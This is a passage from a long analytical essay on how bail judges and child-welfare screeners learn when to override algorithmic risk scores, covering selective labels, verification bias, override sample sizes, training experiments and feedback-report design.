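The second condition is a bigger problem. Collins, in *Expertise*, points out that judges don't get rapid feedback on their parole decisions, and officials who screen reports of child abuse have almost the same difficulty. Allegheny's model predicts what will happen in the two years after a report, and in that time the county's hotline staff make over 40,000 further decisions on weekdays alone. By then a screener is unlikely to remember what made one caller sound convincing.

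Bad outcomes are also rare in the cases that officials most often treat leniently. Suppose a worker closes 200 reports about children who each have a 0.5 per cent chance of later being removed from home. The chance that none of them is removed is 37 per cent, and it would still be 13 per cent if the true risk were twice as high. A clean record over 200 cases is therefore weak evidence that the worker closed the right ones.

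Many cases provide no feedback at all, a problem known as selective labels. A judge's visible mistakes are all releases, because no one observes what detained defendants would have done if released. A judge who learned only from visible mistakes would keep getting stricter, even if the extra detentions prevented little crime.

### How many overrides a judge would need

Suppose a judge wants to compare the defendants she releases on her own judgement with similar defendants chosen by the model. Suppose also that the true misconduct rates are 18.4 per cent for her choices and 16 per cent for the model's, the same gap that Angelova and colleagues estimated between judges and their model. How many outcomes would she need to see to tell the two rates apart?

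The usual standard is a test that detects a real difference 80 per cent of the time (its power) and wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time when none exists. The number of outcomes needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 0.16 and 0.184, this comes to about 3,900 in each group.

At the rates in the bail study, a judge would need roughly 260 years to collect 3,900 outcomes from overrides. If the study's 37,855 cases were spread evenly over 62 judges and three and a half years, each judge decided about 174 a year. At the study's override rates, a judge would release about 15 people a year against a recommendation to detain, and detain 17 or 18 against a recommendation to release. Only the releases produce outcomes. The estimate assumes that the study's data include each judge's whole caseload, but a judge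 with ten times as many cases would still need 26 years.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the two groups of defendants would differ. People released against a recommendation to detain have higher scores than other released defendants, so a larger share of them will commit misconduct even if the judge chose them well. The judge would have to compare their misconduct rate with the rate their scores predicted. If she somehow knew the predicted rate exactly, she would need only about 1,900 outcomes, which would take roughly 125 years to collect.

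A judge can learn without meeting a statistician's standard by shifting her view a little with each case, but the shifts will often be in the wrong direction. Over five years, she would see the results of about 75 lenient overrides. If the true misconduct rate among them is 18.4 per cent, and the model's choices would have produced a rate of 16 per cent, there is about a one-in-three chance that she will observe a rate of 16 per cent or less. She would then have reason to think that her overrides were at least as good as the model's choices.

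A judge can detect larger errors sooner. Distinguishing a rate of 16 per cent from a rate of 32 per cent takes about 108 outcomes in each group, which a judge would collect in seven years. But that figure counts all lenient overrides together. A judge who wanted to assess defendants with new jobs, supportive families and addictions separately would have only a few cases of each a year.

The 62 judges together would make about 930 lenient overrides a year, so a court that pooled their results could reach 3,900 in a little over four years. The court would learn the average outcome of these overrides, but that average could hide large differences between judges.

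### Learning only from the cases one acts on

Small samples are not the only obstacle. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show that a person can fail to learn whether a model is better than they are even after an unlimited number of cases. Their argument is a mathematical model of someone supervising a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. For each case:

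1. The person and the machine each form a yes-or-no view about whether action is warranted.
2. The person combines the two views, giving the machine's more weight the more likely they think it is to be the better judge, and acts if the probability that action is warranted is high enough.
3. If the person acts, they find out whether action was warranted. They compare this with the machine's view and revise their opinion of the machine by Bayes' rule.
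4. If the person doesn't act, they find out nothing and leave their opinion unchanged.

De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last two steps verification bias. The person starts with no prejudice against the machine and does the best they can in each case. But their opinion of the machine affects which cases they act on, and so which evidence they see.

A hotline example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of reports involve a child in danger, and that a screener should investigate whenever the risk is above 10 per cent. The screener correctly judges 80 per cent of dangerous reports and 80 per cent of safe ones. A good model would flag 90 per cent of dangerous reports and 10 per cent of safe ones, while a poor model would flag 60 per cent of dangerous reports and 30 per cent of safe ones. The screener has the good model but doesn't know which of the two it is.

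While the screener trusts the model, she investigates only the reports it flags. Out of 1,000 reports, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones. A good model is 1.5 times as likely as a poor one to flag a report correctly, so each correct flag multiplies the odds that the model is good by 1.5. A poor model is three times as likely to raise a false alarm, so each false alarm divides those odds by 3. Because she sees equal numbers of each, she gradually loses confidence in a good model.

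Once she has lost confidence in the model, she uses her own judgement to decide which families to investigate. She now sees many cases where she was worried, the model predicted low risk, and the family turned out to be fine. These cases restore her confidence in the model, and the cycle starts again. She keeps going back to overriding the model without ever settling on an accurate view of how reliable it is.

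With these accuracy rates, the general results from de Véricourt and Gurkan work out as follows:

| The model is | Share of cases that warrant action | The person's belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the person | 23% or less | Wavers forever |
| Better than the person | More than 23% | Settles on the truth |
| Worse than the person | 58% or less | Settles on the truth |
| Worse than the person | More than 58% | May settle on the truth or on the mistaken view that the model is better |

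The last row could matter for bail. A judge finds out how a defendant would behave only by releasing them, and release is warranted for most defendants. Suppose that 85 per cent of 1,000 defendants would behave well, and that a poor model recommends releasing 60 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the others. A judge who trusts the model will release 555 people, of whom 510 will behave well. That looks like an excellent record, so the judge will trust the model even more. The judge can't see that another 340 people who would have behaved well are in jail. A judge who started out sceptical, and so released people on their own judgement, would probably have noticed how often the model was wrong about the people they released.

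The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were not stuck in this way, since they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. The risk is greater where officials almost never override the tool, as with ICE's detention tool.

### When the trap disappears

The first solution is for the person to find out whether action was warranted in every case, including those where they didn't act. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the person's belief then always converges on the truth. The second is to learn from the cases where nobody checked. In the hotline example, a good model flags 180 reports in 1,000 and a poor one flags 330, so the number of flags is evidence of which model the screener has. A screener who used this evidence fully would also reach the truth. In the example, she needs to give the unchecked cases only about 37 per cent of their proper weight to do so.

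But the second remedy requires the screener to know how common danger is and exactly what a good model and a poor one would look like. In a real county, a model that flags few families might be accurate or might be missing children in danger. Seeing more outcomes is more dependable.

The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the person knows their own accuracy, that the machine's quality never changes, and that once we know whether action was warranted, the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated. In addition, the person never acts just to test the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan justify this by the high stakes. A judge, for example, wouldn't release someone as an experiment. Most of the other assumptions make learning easier than it is in practice, so real officials could well do worse than the theory predicts. However, the paper's results are mathematical, so they can't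 show how often officials fall into this trap.

Distrust makes the problem worse. The unprejudiced screener keeps returning to a good model, but if she gave each of its errors more than about 2.3 times the proper weight, she would eventually stop using it permanently. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, and this is one way that reaction could do permanent damage.

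An extension of the theory comes closer to the problem of complementarity. In it, a person has to learn whether to act only when both they and the model favour action, or when either does. Someone who acts only when both agree will check only cases that the model flagged. They take each of these as evidence that the model flags too much and needs a second opinion, even when the flag was right. So a person can become certain of the wrong rule without distrusting the model.

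### Showing officials what they already understand

A model's designers also affect what people learn by choosing what to show them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that chooses, up to a limit, which facts about a case a person will see. The algorithm gives no score or recommendation. The person makes the prediction, using their own beliefs about how much each fact matters.

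In their set-up, the true outcome is a weighted sum of independent facts, all measured on a common scale. Fact *i* has a true weight *a*ᵢ, and the person gives it a weight *h*ᵢ. If the person is right about the average outcome, their expected squared error is:

sum of *a*ᵢ² over the hidden facts + sum of (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² over the facts shown

Hiding an important fact increases the error, but so does showing a fact that the person badly misjudges. Showing a fact reduces the error only if the person gives it a weight that has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true weight.

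Noti and colleagues give the example of a doctor with three possible tests, whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she greatly overrates the most informative test. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once:

| Tests the doctor sees | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
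| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

If the doctor will see only one patient, it is best for the algorithm to hide the most informative test, because she doesn't yet know how to read it and would make a larger error with it than with no tests at all. But if the algorithm keeps hiding the test, she will never learn to read it. Over three or more patients, showing her every test from the start produces less total error, though the error for the first patient is larger.

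The main result is that the algorithm never needs a gradual curriculum, because showing some fixed set of facts every time is always at least as good as changing the set over time. The best set is more informative when the designer values future accuracy more or the person learns faster. A designer who values future accuracy enough should always show the most informative set that the limit allows.

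In a second example from the paper, the algorithm can show a person one of two facts, and the person at first misreads which way the more informative one points. If the person learns its true weight after one use, showing that fact is worthwhile when the designer values each period's accuracy at least 61 per cent as much as the previous period's. If each use removes only a tenth of the remaining error in the weight, the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

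This discount can also represent the chance that the person will still be using the tool next time. An agency whose screeners soon leave therefore has less reason to accept early mistakes so that they can learn. In public decisions, defendants and families would bear the consequences of those mistakes but gain nothing from what the official learns.

The theory assumes that people move closer to the truth about a fact each time they see it, but it doesn't specify what feedback they learn from. Public decisions often lack that feedback. A judge could look at defendants' employment histories a thousand times and learn little about how much weight to give them if the people she misjudged are in jail and can't prove her wrong. The theory also treats facts as independent, so it leaves out one of the main errors in the radiology experiment, which was neglecting the overlap between facts. The algorithm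 can show officials only what it has on record, so it can't teach them how to weigh their private information.

### What people infer from a success or a failure

People see so few outcomes that they have to generalise from them. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that they do this as if the AI were a person. We usually expect someone who fails an easy task to fail harder ones, and someone who succeeds at a hard task to manage easier ones. In an experiment with standardised maths questions, participants applied the same reasoning to an AI, both in their initial expectations and in how they revised them. But the AI's performance was unrelated to how difficult people found the questions.

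Officials could easily make the same kind of inference about risk scores, although AI systems have improved greatly at mathematics since then and a risk score is a different kind of tool from one that answers questions. When Allegheny's software showed impossible scores of 0 for newborns, a screener might have concluded that if the tool couldn't handle a newborn, it must be useless for a complicated family. Conversely, a worker who sees a model summarise a long family history correctly may assume that it also counted something as obvious as a parent's conviction. Some Douglas County workers did expect their tool to use criminal records, although it's not known whether they reasoned this way.

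A risk score's failures are also hard to recognise. If a model correctly gives 100 defendants a 10 per cent risk each, about ten of them will commit misconduct. Those ten cases aren't errors in the score, but a judge who remembers them as errors will underestimate the model.

People may also learn less from a good record when it belongs to a machine. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 online participants identical sequences of successes and failures and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised participants' expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. If officials react the same way, a model that visibly performs well will gain their confidence more slowly than an equally good colleague would.

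A reliable model could also make it harder for officials to develop their own judgement. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people retain what they learn from checking an assistant's answers, and that they check less when they believe it is always right. They might therefore learn more from an assistant known to make mistakes than from one they believe is always right, even if both explain the correct answer every time. This "accuracy paradox" is still a hypothesis. It would matter most for new staff, who have never done the job without a score, unlike many of Allegheny's screeners at the time of the software fault.

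### When the model changes

Officials' knowledge of a model may become outdated when the agency updates it. Allegheny dropped one of the two outcomes that its model originally predicted, and ICE changed its tool's recommendations from one day to the next. If a court replaced its model every three years, a judge with 15 lenient overrides a year would see the results of only 45 before starting again. Even if she knew the misconduct rate should be 16 per cent, she could reliably detect a problem only if the rate among her overrides were about double that.

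Some of what a judge learns stays useful after the model is updated, such as how to tell whether an employer's letter is genuine. But the right adjustment to the score depends on what the score already includes. In the earlier example of text reminders, a judge might learn over several years to correct for the old model's overestimates. Once the developers retrain the model on recent cases, the same correction counts the effect of the reminders twice, and she will release people she should not.

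An update can even make the model better without improving the decisions. Noti and colleagues cite research showing that people don't always do better with a more accurate algorithm. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the official decided the 100 cases in which they had private information and got 90 right, which raised the total from 800 correct decisions to 830. Now suppose a new version of the model uses the case notes and gets 95 of those 100 right. The model alone would make 835 correct decisions, but if the official keeps overriding it in the same cases, the total will stay at 830. The official would have to see about 430 outcomes for each way of deciding to notice from experience that the model is now more accurate in those cases.

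## Training and feedback that could shorten the learning curve

Training could give officials some of the evidence that their everyday work doesn't provide. Research on such training starts from the discouraging result that people working with a model have, on average, done worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations, although people with a model did better than people alone by 0.64. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, as officials usually do.

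That average combines two different situations. When people were more accurate than the model, the pair outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the model was more accurate, the pair did worse than the model alone by 0.54. One of the pooled papers includes an example of each. In identifying birds in photographs, software was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people managed only 55 per cent, and the two together reached 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Models usually predict misconduct better than judges do, so bail probably resembles the hotel reviews, and judges may need help recognising when to override.

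Newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that a person and an AI working together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. But that review excludes simple predictive models, so it is only indirect evidence about risk scores.

### Experiments that gave people little chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is partly due to how researchers ran the experiments. They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. Typically, people came for a single session, judged about 30 cases without any practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions where participants learned the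 correct answers (outcome feedback), and none randomly assigned who received it.

Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback. The third column shows how far the pair did better or worse than whichever of the person and the model was more accurate, in standard deviations:

| Conditions | Results | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
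| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows cover experiments that also showed people how the model had reached its output. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the model was right, because they can then learn which explanations to trust. This is plausible, but it depends on 24 results. In the other 74 results with feedback, people saw no explanations, and feedback made no apparent difference.

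Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but they still describe their findings as correlational. In three experiments with published data on each case, they also found that participants learned to side with a more accurate model only when something in the case signalled that the model was likely to be right.

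In 94 of the 98 results with feedback, people learned the correct answer after every case. Courts and hotlines can't offer that, so these experiments show what feedback might achieve under much better conditions than officials have.

### Teaching what the model uses and what it misses

Disclosing a model's inputs reduced errors in the forecasting experiment described earlier, but some agencies have not disclosed even those. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that Allegheny's hotline workers had little or no opportunity to learn about their tool or how to work with it. The researchers began designing training materials with the workers' help.

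A list of inputs doesn't show how the model used them in a particular case. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment that tested whether showing this helps loan evaluators. The evaluators saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on real applications. The researchers varied how much the evaluators knew about the applicants and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

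Tian Lu, who led the work at Arizona State University, explained in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from the few cases in which evaluators corrected it. Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more selective. They did best when the rationale seemed to contradict itself. For example, an algorithm might rate a borrower as risky but list a steady income and a clean repayment record as its main reasons. An evaluator who notices this has grounds to look again, even without any private information about the borrower.

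Lu said that loan officers and the algorithm together turned away fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The experiment varied what the officers could see, so it doesn't show that telling officials to be more sceptical would help, although ASU News describes the officers as having been "encouraged" to question the algorithm.

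Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar result from a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. It isn't clear whether evaluators used to explanations would still judge well when to disagree with the machine without them. If they wouldn't, the explanations are an aid that an agency must keep providing, not training.

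### Showing people their own record

People can't tell when to rely on a model unless they know how accurate their own judgments are, and the obvious remedy is to tell them. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Australian psychology students, who judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right.

In the main experiment, 162 students could request an algorithm's answer if they waited one second for it. They knew the algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time on both easy and hard images. Without help, students got about 95 per cent of the easy images right but did little better than chance on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the algorithm for every hard image and no easy ones.

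After each block of 80 images, some students saw a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard images and how often they had asked for help. The summary had no overall effect on how often students asked for help. Among students who had practised only on easy images, those who saw it asked for help in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suspect that these students used the summary to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

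An agency could easily make the same mistake by sending a judge her own misconduct rate with nothing to compare it to. In a later experiment, Liang and colleagues added the algorithm's accuracy to the summary. Students asked for help with hard images more often than in the earlier experiment. But the researchers had also changed the bonus for good performance, and every student saw the new summary, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the comparison.

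In the same experiments, some students happened to see the algorithm make several mistakes early on but kept using it for hard images. Liang and colleagues think this is because the students had been warned to expect mistakes. If so, telling officials in advance that about one in ten people with a 10 per cent risk will commit misconduct might stop them from losing confidence in a sound score when some of those people do.

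### Teaching where the person or the model does better

Half the students in the main experiment practised on hard images as well as easy ones, with feedback after each. They later requested help with 40 per cent of the hard images, compared with 30 per cent for the other students. Both groups requested it for only 8 per cent of the easy images. The extra practice didn't make students better at seeing which way the dots moved, but it seems to have taught them where they were weak. Officials need to know this about themselves to use a model selectively.

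In the main experiment, students got about 78 per cent of images right. The algorithm alone would have got 70 per cent, and a student who used it for exactly the hard images would have got about 82 per cent. So the students achieved complementarity, but missed part of the possible gain.

Explaining the best policy didn't close the remaining gap. In the later experiment, half of 65 students read a hint that they could get 70 per cent of the hard images right by using the algorithm for them. They requested it for 56 per cent of those images, compared with 47 per cent among students without the hint, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' accuracy on hard images was almost the same, at 65 and 63 per cent. Students with the hint reached a high score in more blocks, but the researchers made that comparison only after finding no overall effect. Some students said they wanted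 to beat the algorithm, and information about its accuracy would not change that.

All this took place in a single sitting, and the students could see at a glance which images were hard. A judge looking at two defendants with the same score usually has no such cue, so someone first has to find out which kinds of case the person judges better than the model.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this step. Their software searches past cases for groups in which people ought to change how they use the model. A language model then describes each group in plain words, such as clear, uncongested roads at night. Each group becomes a lesson:

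1. The participant judges an example with the model's answer on screen.
2. They learn whether they were right and whether the model was.
3. They see a description of the whole group, how accurate people and the model are in it, and advice either to use the model's answer or to ignore it.

Participants then repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier study, the researchers asked people to work out the descriptions for themselves. Only half described the groups accurately, and those people made better decisions afterwards than the rest.

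Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on paid online participants. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. People were right 72 per cent of the time and the model 78 per cent. Lessons raised the accuracy of people working with the model by 5.2 per cent. In another task, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the lessons had no effect. Displaying the advice beside each question, without lessons, made participants less accurate. The method evidently doesn't work for every task, even when the model is much better at some subjects than others.

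An agency would struggle to supply the data this method needs, which includes the right answer in each past case and what a person would have decided without the model. The software also groups cases using only information available to the model, so it could produce a rule such as "don't rely on the score for newborns" but not one that depends on whether the caller saw the injury happen. The lessons could therefore show officials where a model is weak, but not how to weigh information the model lacks.

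### Practice cases

Practice files could cover private information, such as a caller's story or an officer's report that the model doesn't use. They also save time. A judge in the bail study made about 15 lenient overrides a year, so 200 practice files would give her as many examples as 13 years on the bench.

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested training for child-maltreatment screening in *Training Towards Critical Use*. They point out that most research on training assumes each case has a right answer that matches both the model's target and the decision-maker's goal. In child protection, removing a child from home is only a proxy for harm, so they studied how people disagreed with the model instead of scoring their accuracy. In a randomised online experiment, novices who practised came to disagree with the model in ways similar to experienced workers.

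Teaching new workers to override a model the way experienced workers do is an improvement only if the experienced workers are worth imitating. Allegheny's experienced screeners seem to be, judging by how well they coped with the faulty scores. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found no clear relationship between experience and skill among bail judges, so a new judge who learned to disagree with the model the way experienced judges do might learn nothing useful.

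A court could instead use old cases with known outcomes, but outcomes are known only for defendants who were released. Strict judges release few of the defendants who worry them, so trainees who studied those judges' files might conclude that worrying signs don't matter. Using files from the most lenient judges would reduce this problem.

Trainees would also learn little from single outcomes, because even defendants with high scores usually behave well. So after each file, they should see what happened to a large group of similar defendants. They might learn, for instance, that among defendants with the same score, those with an out-of-state address missed court about as often as the rest.

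### Building a habit of checking

Another approach is to make people practise good behaviour in the hope that it lasts. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) gave participants a machine-learning aid for identifying patterns in ship movements. The researchers first required participants to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often, then let them choose.

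Participants gathered less evidence and used the aid less than they had been required to, but still did better than in trials without it. The habit seems to have partly persisted, at least for a while and on the same task. However, because Patton and colleagues compare these results with unaided trials, the improvement includes whatever the aid itself contributed. To isolate the effect of the training, an experiment would need a comparison group that had the aid and free choice from the start.

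People may lose the habit of checking a model fastest when the model is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua theorizes that a better model gives people less reason to make an effort, so a person paired with a very good model may do worse than one paired with a weaker model. An agency might counter this by occasionally giving screeners practice files with deliberately false scores. If screeners accept a low score for a family with a long and serious history, they have probably stopped opening the records. The agency should keep these files out of live cases, where a false score could lead to a real mistake.

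### Teaching judges what skilled judges attend to

Of the experiments described so far, only those in lending involved people deciding real cases. Participants in the others included students, online volunteers and novices. The bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang concerns real judges, and it suggests training judges more directly, by teaching them to attend to the factors that the more accurate judges rated highly in the survey, such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

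For this training to reduce misconduct, four things must be true:

1. The judges in the high-skill group are better at the job, not just luckier.
2. They are better because of the facts they attend to.
3. Those facts predict misconduct among defendants with the same score.
4. Other judges can learn to give the facts the right weight.

The difference in skill seems to be real, but the evidence that it comes from these particular facts is much weaker. Seven of the 11 high-skill judges rated mental health as important, compared with four of the 17 others. If the two groups were alike, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in twenty, and the survey asked about 19 factors, so one such gap could easily arise by chance. The extra facts the researchers coded from the written reports also explained almost none of the skilled judges' advantage.

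If skilled judges do better partly because they order addiction treatment, a judge who learned only to notice addiction might see it as another reason for detention and make worse decisions than before.

It would be safer to begin training with what low-skill judges overreacted to, such as an out-of-state address or a recent shocking case. A court can check its own records for both patterns, and correcting them doesn't require knowing how skilled judges think.

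A court could then test the training by giving it to a random half of its judges. At the caseload in the bail study, 31 judges would release almost 4,500 defendants in a year, enough in principle to detect an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. But judges differ so much from each other that the court should also compare each judge with their own earlier record. It would have to compare misconduct at equal release rates, as in the bail study.

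### A feedback report from an agency's own records

Most agencies already have the score, the recommendation, the decision and some later outcomes, which is much of what they need to show officials how their overrides turn out. They usually lack a usable reason for each override. Officials should choose the reason from a short list, because "flight risk" could mean almost anything, and they should choose it before they know the outcome, because people can invent a better reason afterwards.

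The report would compare the outcomes of each official's lenient overrides with what the scores predicted. It would also show the official's overall rate of lenient decisions beside the rates of colleagues with similar cases. Finally, it would group overrides from across the agency by reason, so that officials could see which reasons tend to be good ones.

Raw figures would mislead officials in several ways:

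| Problem | What the official might wrongly conclude | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Detained defendants have no outcomes | Strict overrides never fail | Show how similar defendants fared when lenient colleagues released them |
| People released against a recommendation have higher scores | Lenient overrides are usually mistakes | Compare outcomes with the rate those scores predict |
| Each official has few overrides | One bad year shows poor judgement | Move individual results towards the agency's average |
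| Recent cases have had little time to go wrong | Judgement has improved | Count only cases that have reached the end of the outcome period |
| A decision can change the outcome | A family that did well after a visit didn't need one | Report what the investigator found as well as what happened later |
| The model changes | Old overrides show how to use the new score | Give separate results for each version |

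The correction for small numbers makes a big difference. Suppose a judge released 30 defendants against the model's recommendation. Their scores predicted that eight would commit misconduct, but 11 did, a rate ten percentage points higher than expected. Suppose also that misconduct after such overrides is two points higher than predicted across the court, and that judges' true results vary around this average with a standard deviation of three points. With only 30 cases, chance alone has a standard deviation of about eight points. Under the formula used earlier for how a sensible worker treats a noisy sign of risk, only about 12 per cent of the variation between judges' raw results is real, so the best estimate for this judge is about three points rather than ten.

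Each judge's results will often be too uncertain to teach much, so the results grouped by reason for the override may be the most useful part of the feedback. The 62 judges in the bail study made about 930 lenient overrides a year in total. If a tenth of these cited an employer's letter, the court would have 93 outcomes a year for that reason. If the scores predicted a misconduct rate of 20 per cent for these cases and the true rate was 10 per cent, the court would need roughly 110 outcomes to detect the difference reliably, which would take a little over a year. Detecting a smaller benefit would take much longer. With many reasons on the list, some will look good by luck, so the court should check any promising one against the following year's cases.

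Strict overrides are harder to assess. Suppose a judge jailed 20 people whom the model would have released, and lenient colleagues released similar people with few problems. This suggests she is too strict, but she may have known something about those 20 that the records don't show. The report should present this comparison as a reason to review the files, not as a count of her mistakes. Leaving it out would be worse, because she would see only the cases where leniency failed and could fall into the learning trap described earlier.

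Child-protection agencies face a similar gap, since they may never hear about harm to a child whose report they closed. Hospital records, which the Colorado trial used, would reveal some of that harm even if nobody made another report.

How the agency uses the report will affect what officials learn from it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers' own knowledge of borrowers added more value when the company judged officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved. An agency that judged bail decisions only by misconduct would give judges a reason to jail more people. It should give releases and needless detentions equal prominence, even though it can only estimate needless detentions.

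Individual results should probably go only to the official concerned, at least at first. The bail judges who became stricter just before an election were responding to scrutiny, and a published league table could have the same effect. The agency could send the report to a random half of its staff for a year and compare the two groups' later overrides. It should then withhold the report from everyone for a few months to find out whether officials had learned something or had only been reacting to the latest figures.

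## Changing what the model shows and who decides

Besides training officials, an agency can redesign the tool or change who makes which decisions, so that less depends on what each official has learned.

### Showing facts instead of a score

A score condenses hundreds of facts into one number, so an official who doubts it can't easily tell which facts it already reflects. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that reads the whole file and shows the official a few facts chosen for that case instead of a score. The official can check those facts against the file and combine them with private information. Noti and colleagues also modeled an algorithm that chooses facts, but for people who give some facts the wrong weight. Guo and Spiess assume that officials weigh facts correctly and lack only the time to read them all.

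Software that chooses which facts to show in each case can include rare ones that a standard form would leave out. Suppose 2 per cent of hotline reports concern a child who depends on a ventilator, and half concern a family with an earlier referral. A standard form with space for one fact should show whether there was an earlier referral, because that is harder to guess. The software should show the ventilator whenever there is one. For independent yes-or-no facts and a reader who takes them at face value, Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule is to show those with the largest value of (*x* − *p*)², where *x* is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't, and *p* is the share of cases in which it is true. The ventilator scores 0.96 when there is one and 0.0004 when there isn't, while the earlier referral always scores 0.25.

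The software's choice of which fact to show can be a clue to the rest of the file. If it always shows the most worrying fact and a judge sees only an old shoplifting conviction, the judge can infer that the file contains nothing more worrying. Guo and Spiess call a reader who draws this inference sophisticated. A naive reader doesn't consider why the software chose that fact and assumes the rest of the file is typical.

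A display designed for sophisticated readers can fail badly with naive ones. Suppose a defendant has either no pending charges or one, and either no missed hearings or nine, with all four combinations equally likely. The software can show only one of the two numbers. It shows the pending charges if exactly one of the numbers is zero, and the missed hearings otherwise. A sophisticated judge who sees "no pending charges" can work out that the defendant missed nine hearings, and can infer the hidden number in the other three cases too. A naive judge guesses the average for the hidden number, which is 4.5 for missed hearings and 0.5 for pending charges. The naive judge's mean squared error is 10.25, but it would be only 0.25 if the software always showed the missed hearings.

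Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. Finding the best design for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general as the number of facts and possible cases grows. A sophisticated reader given a design made for naive readers should do at least as well as they do and may infer more.

They tested the idea on data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with a simulated naive reader who had to estimate each home's price and other features. On a scale where 1 is the reader's error with no facts, the error was 0.39 when the software showed the same ten facts about every home, 0.16 when it chose ten for each home, and 0.24 when it showed all 43 available facts. However, the software selected facts partly by whether they moved the reader closer to the home's actual price, which it had on record. A court's software couldn't do this, because nobody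 yet knows whether the defendant will miss a hearing. It could only select facts that moved the reader closer to the model's estimate of that risk, so the gains would probably be smaller.

### Recommending only where advice helps

A recommendation can distort a decision even when the official understands it perfectly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider a judge who faces an extra penalty, such as criticism or an audit, for a mistake that goes against the recommendation. As before, the judge should detain a defendant whose risk is above *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm of a wrongful release and *b* that of a needless detention. An extra penalty *d* for a release that goes wrong after a recommendation to detain lowers the judge's threshold to *b*/(*a* + *b* + *d*). With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *d* = 4, the threshold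 falls from 20 to 11 per cent. A judge whose private information correctly puts a defendant's risk at 15 per cent will then detain someone who should be released.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation when the model's prediction is uncertain. This loses only the little information in a borderline score, and it lets the judge use private information without going against a recommendation. They also show that, under certain conditions, a tool should recommend detention less often if judges are afraid to override that recommendation.

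A later paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), drops the assumption about why people follow advice and assumes only that a recommendation never pushes someone towards the opposite decision. A recommendation then changes a decision only if the person would follow it and would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose a model flags 300 families. If a screener would have investigated 220 of them anyway and ignores the flag for another 50, the flags change 30 decisions, and their value depends on whether those 30 changes are right.

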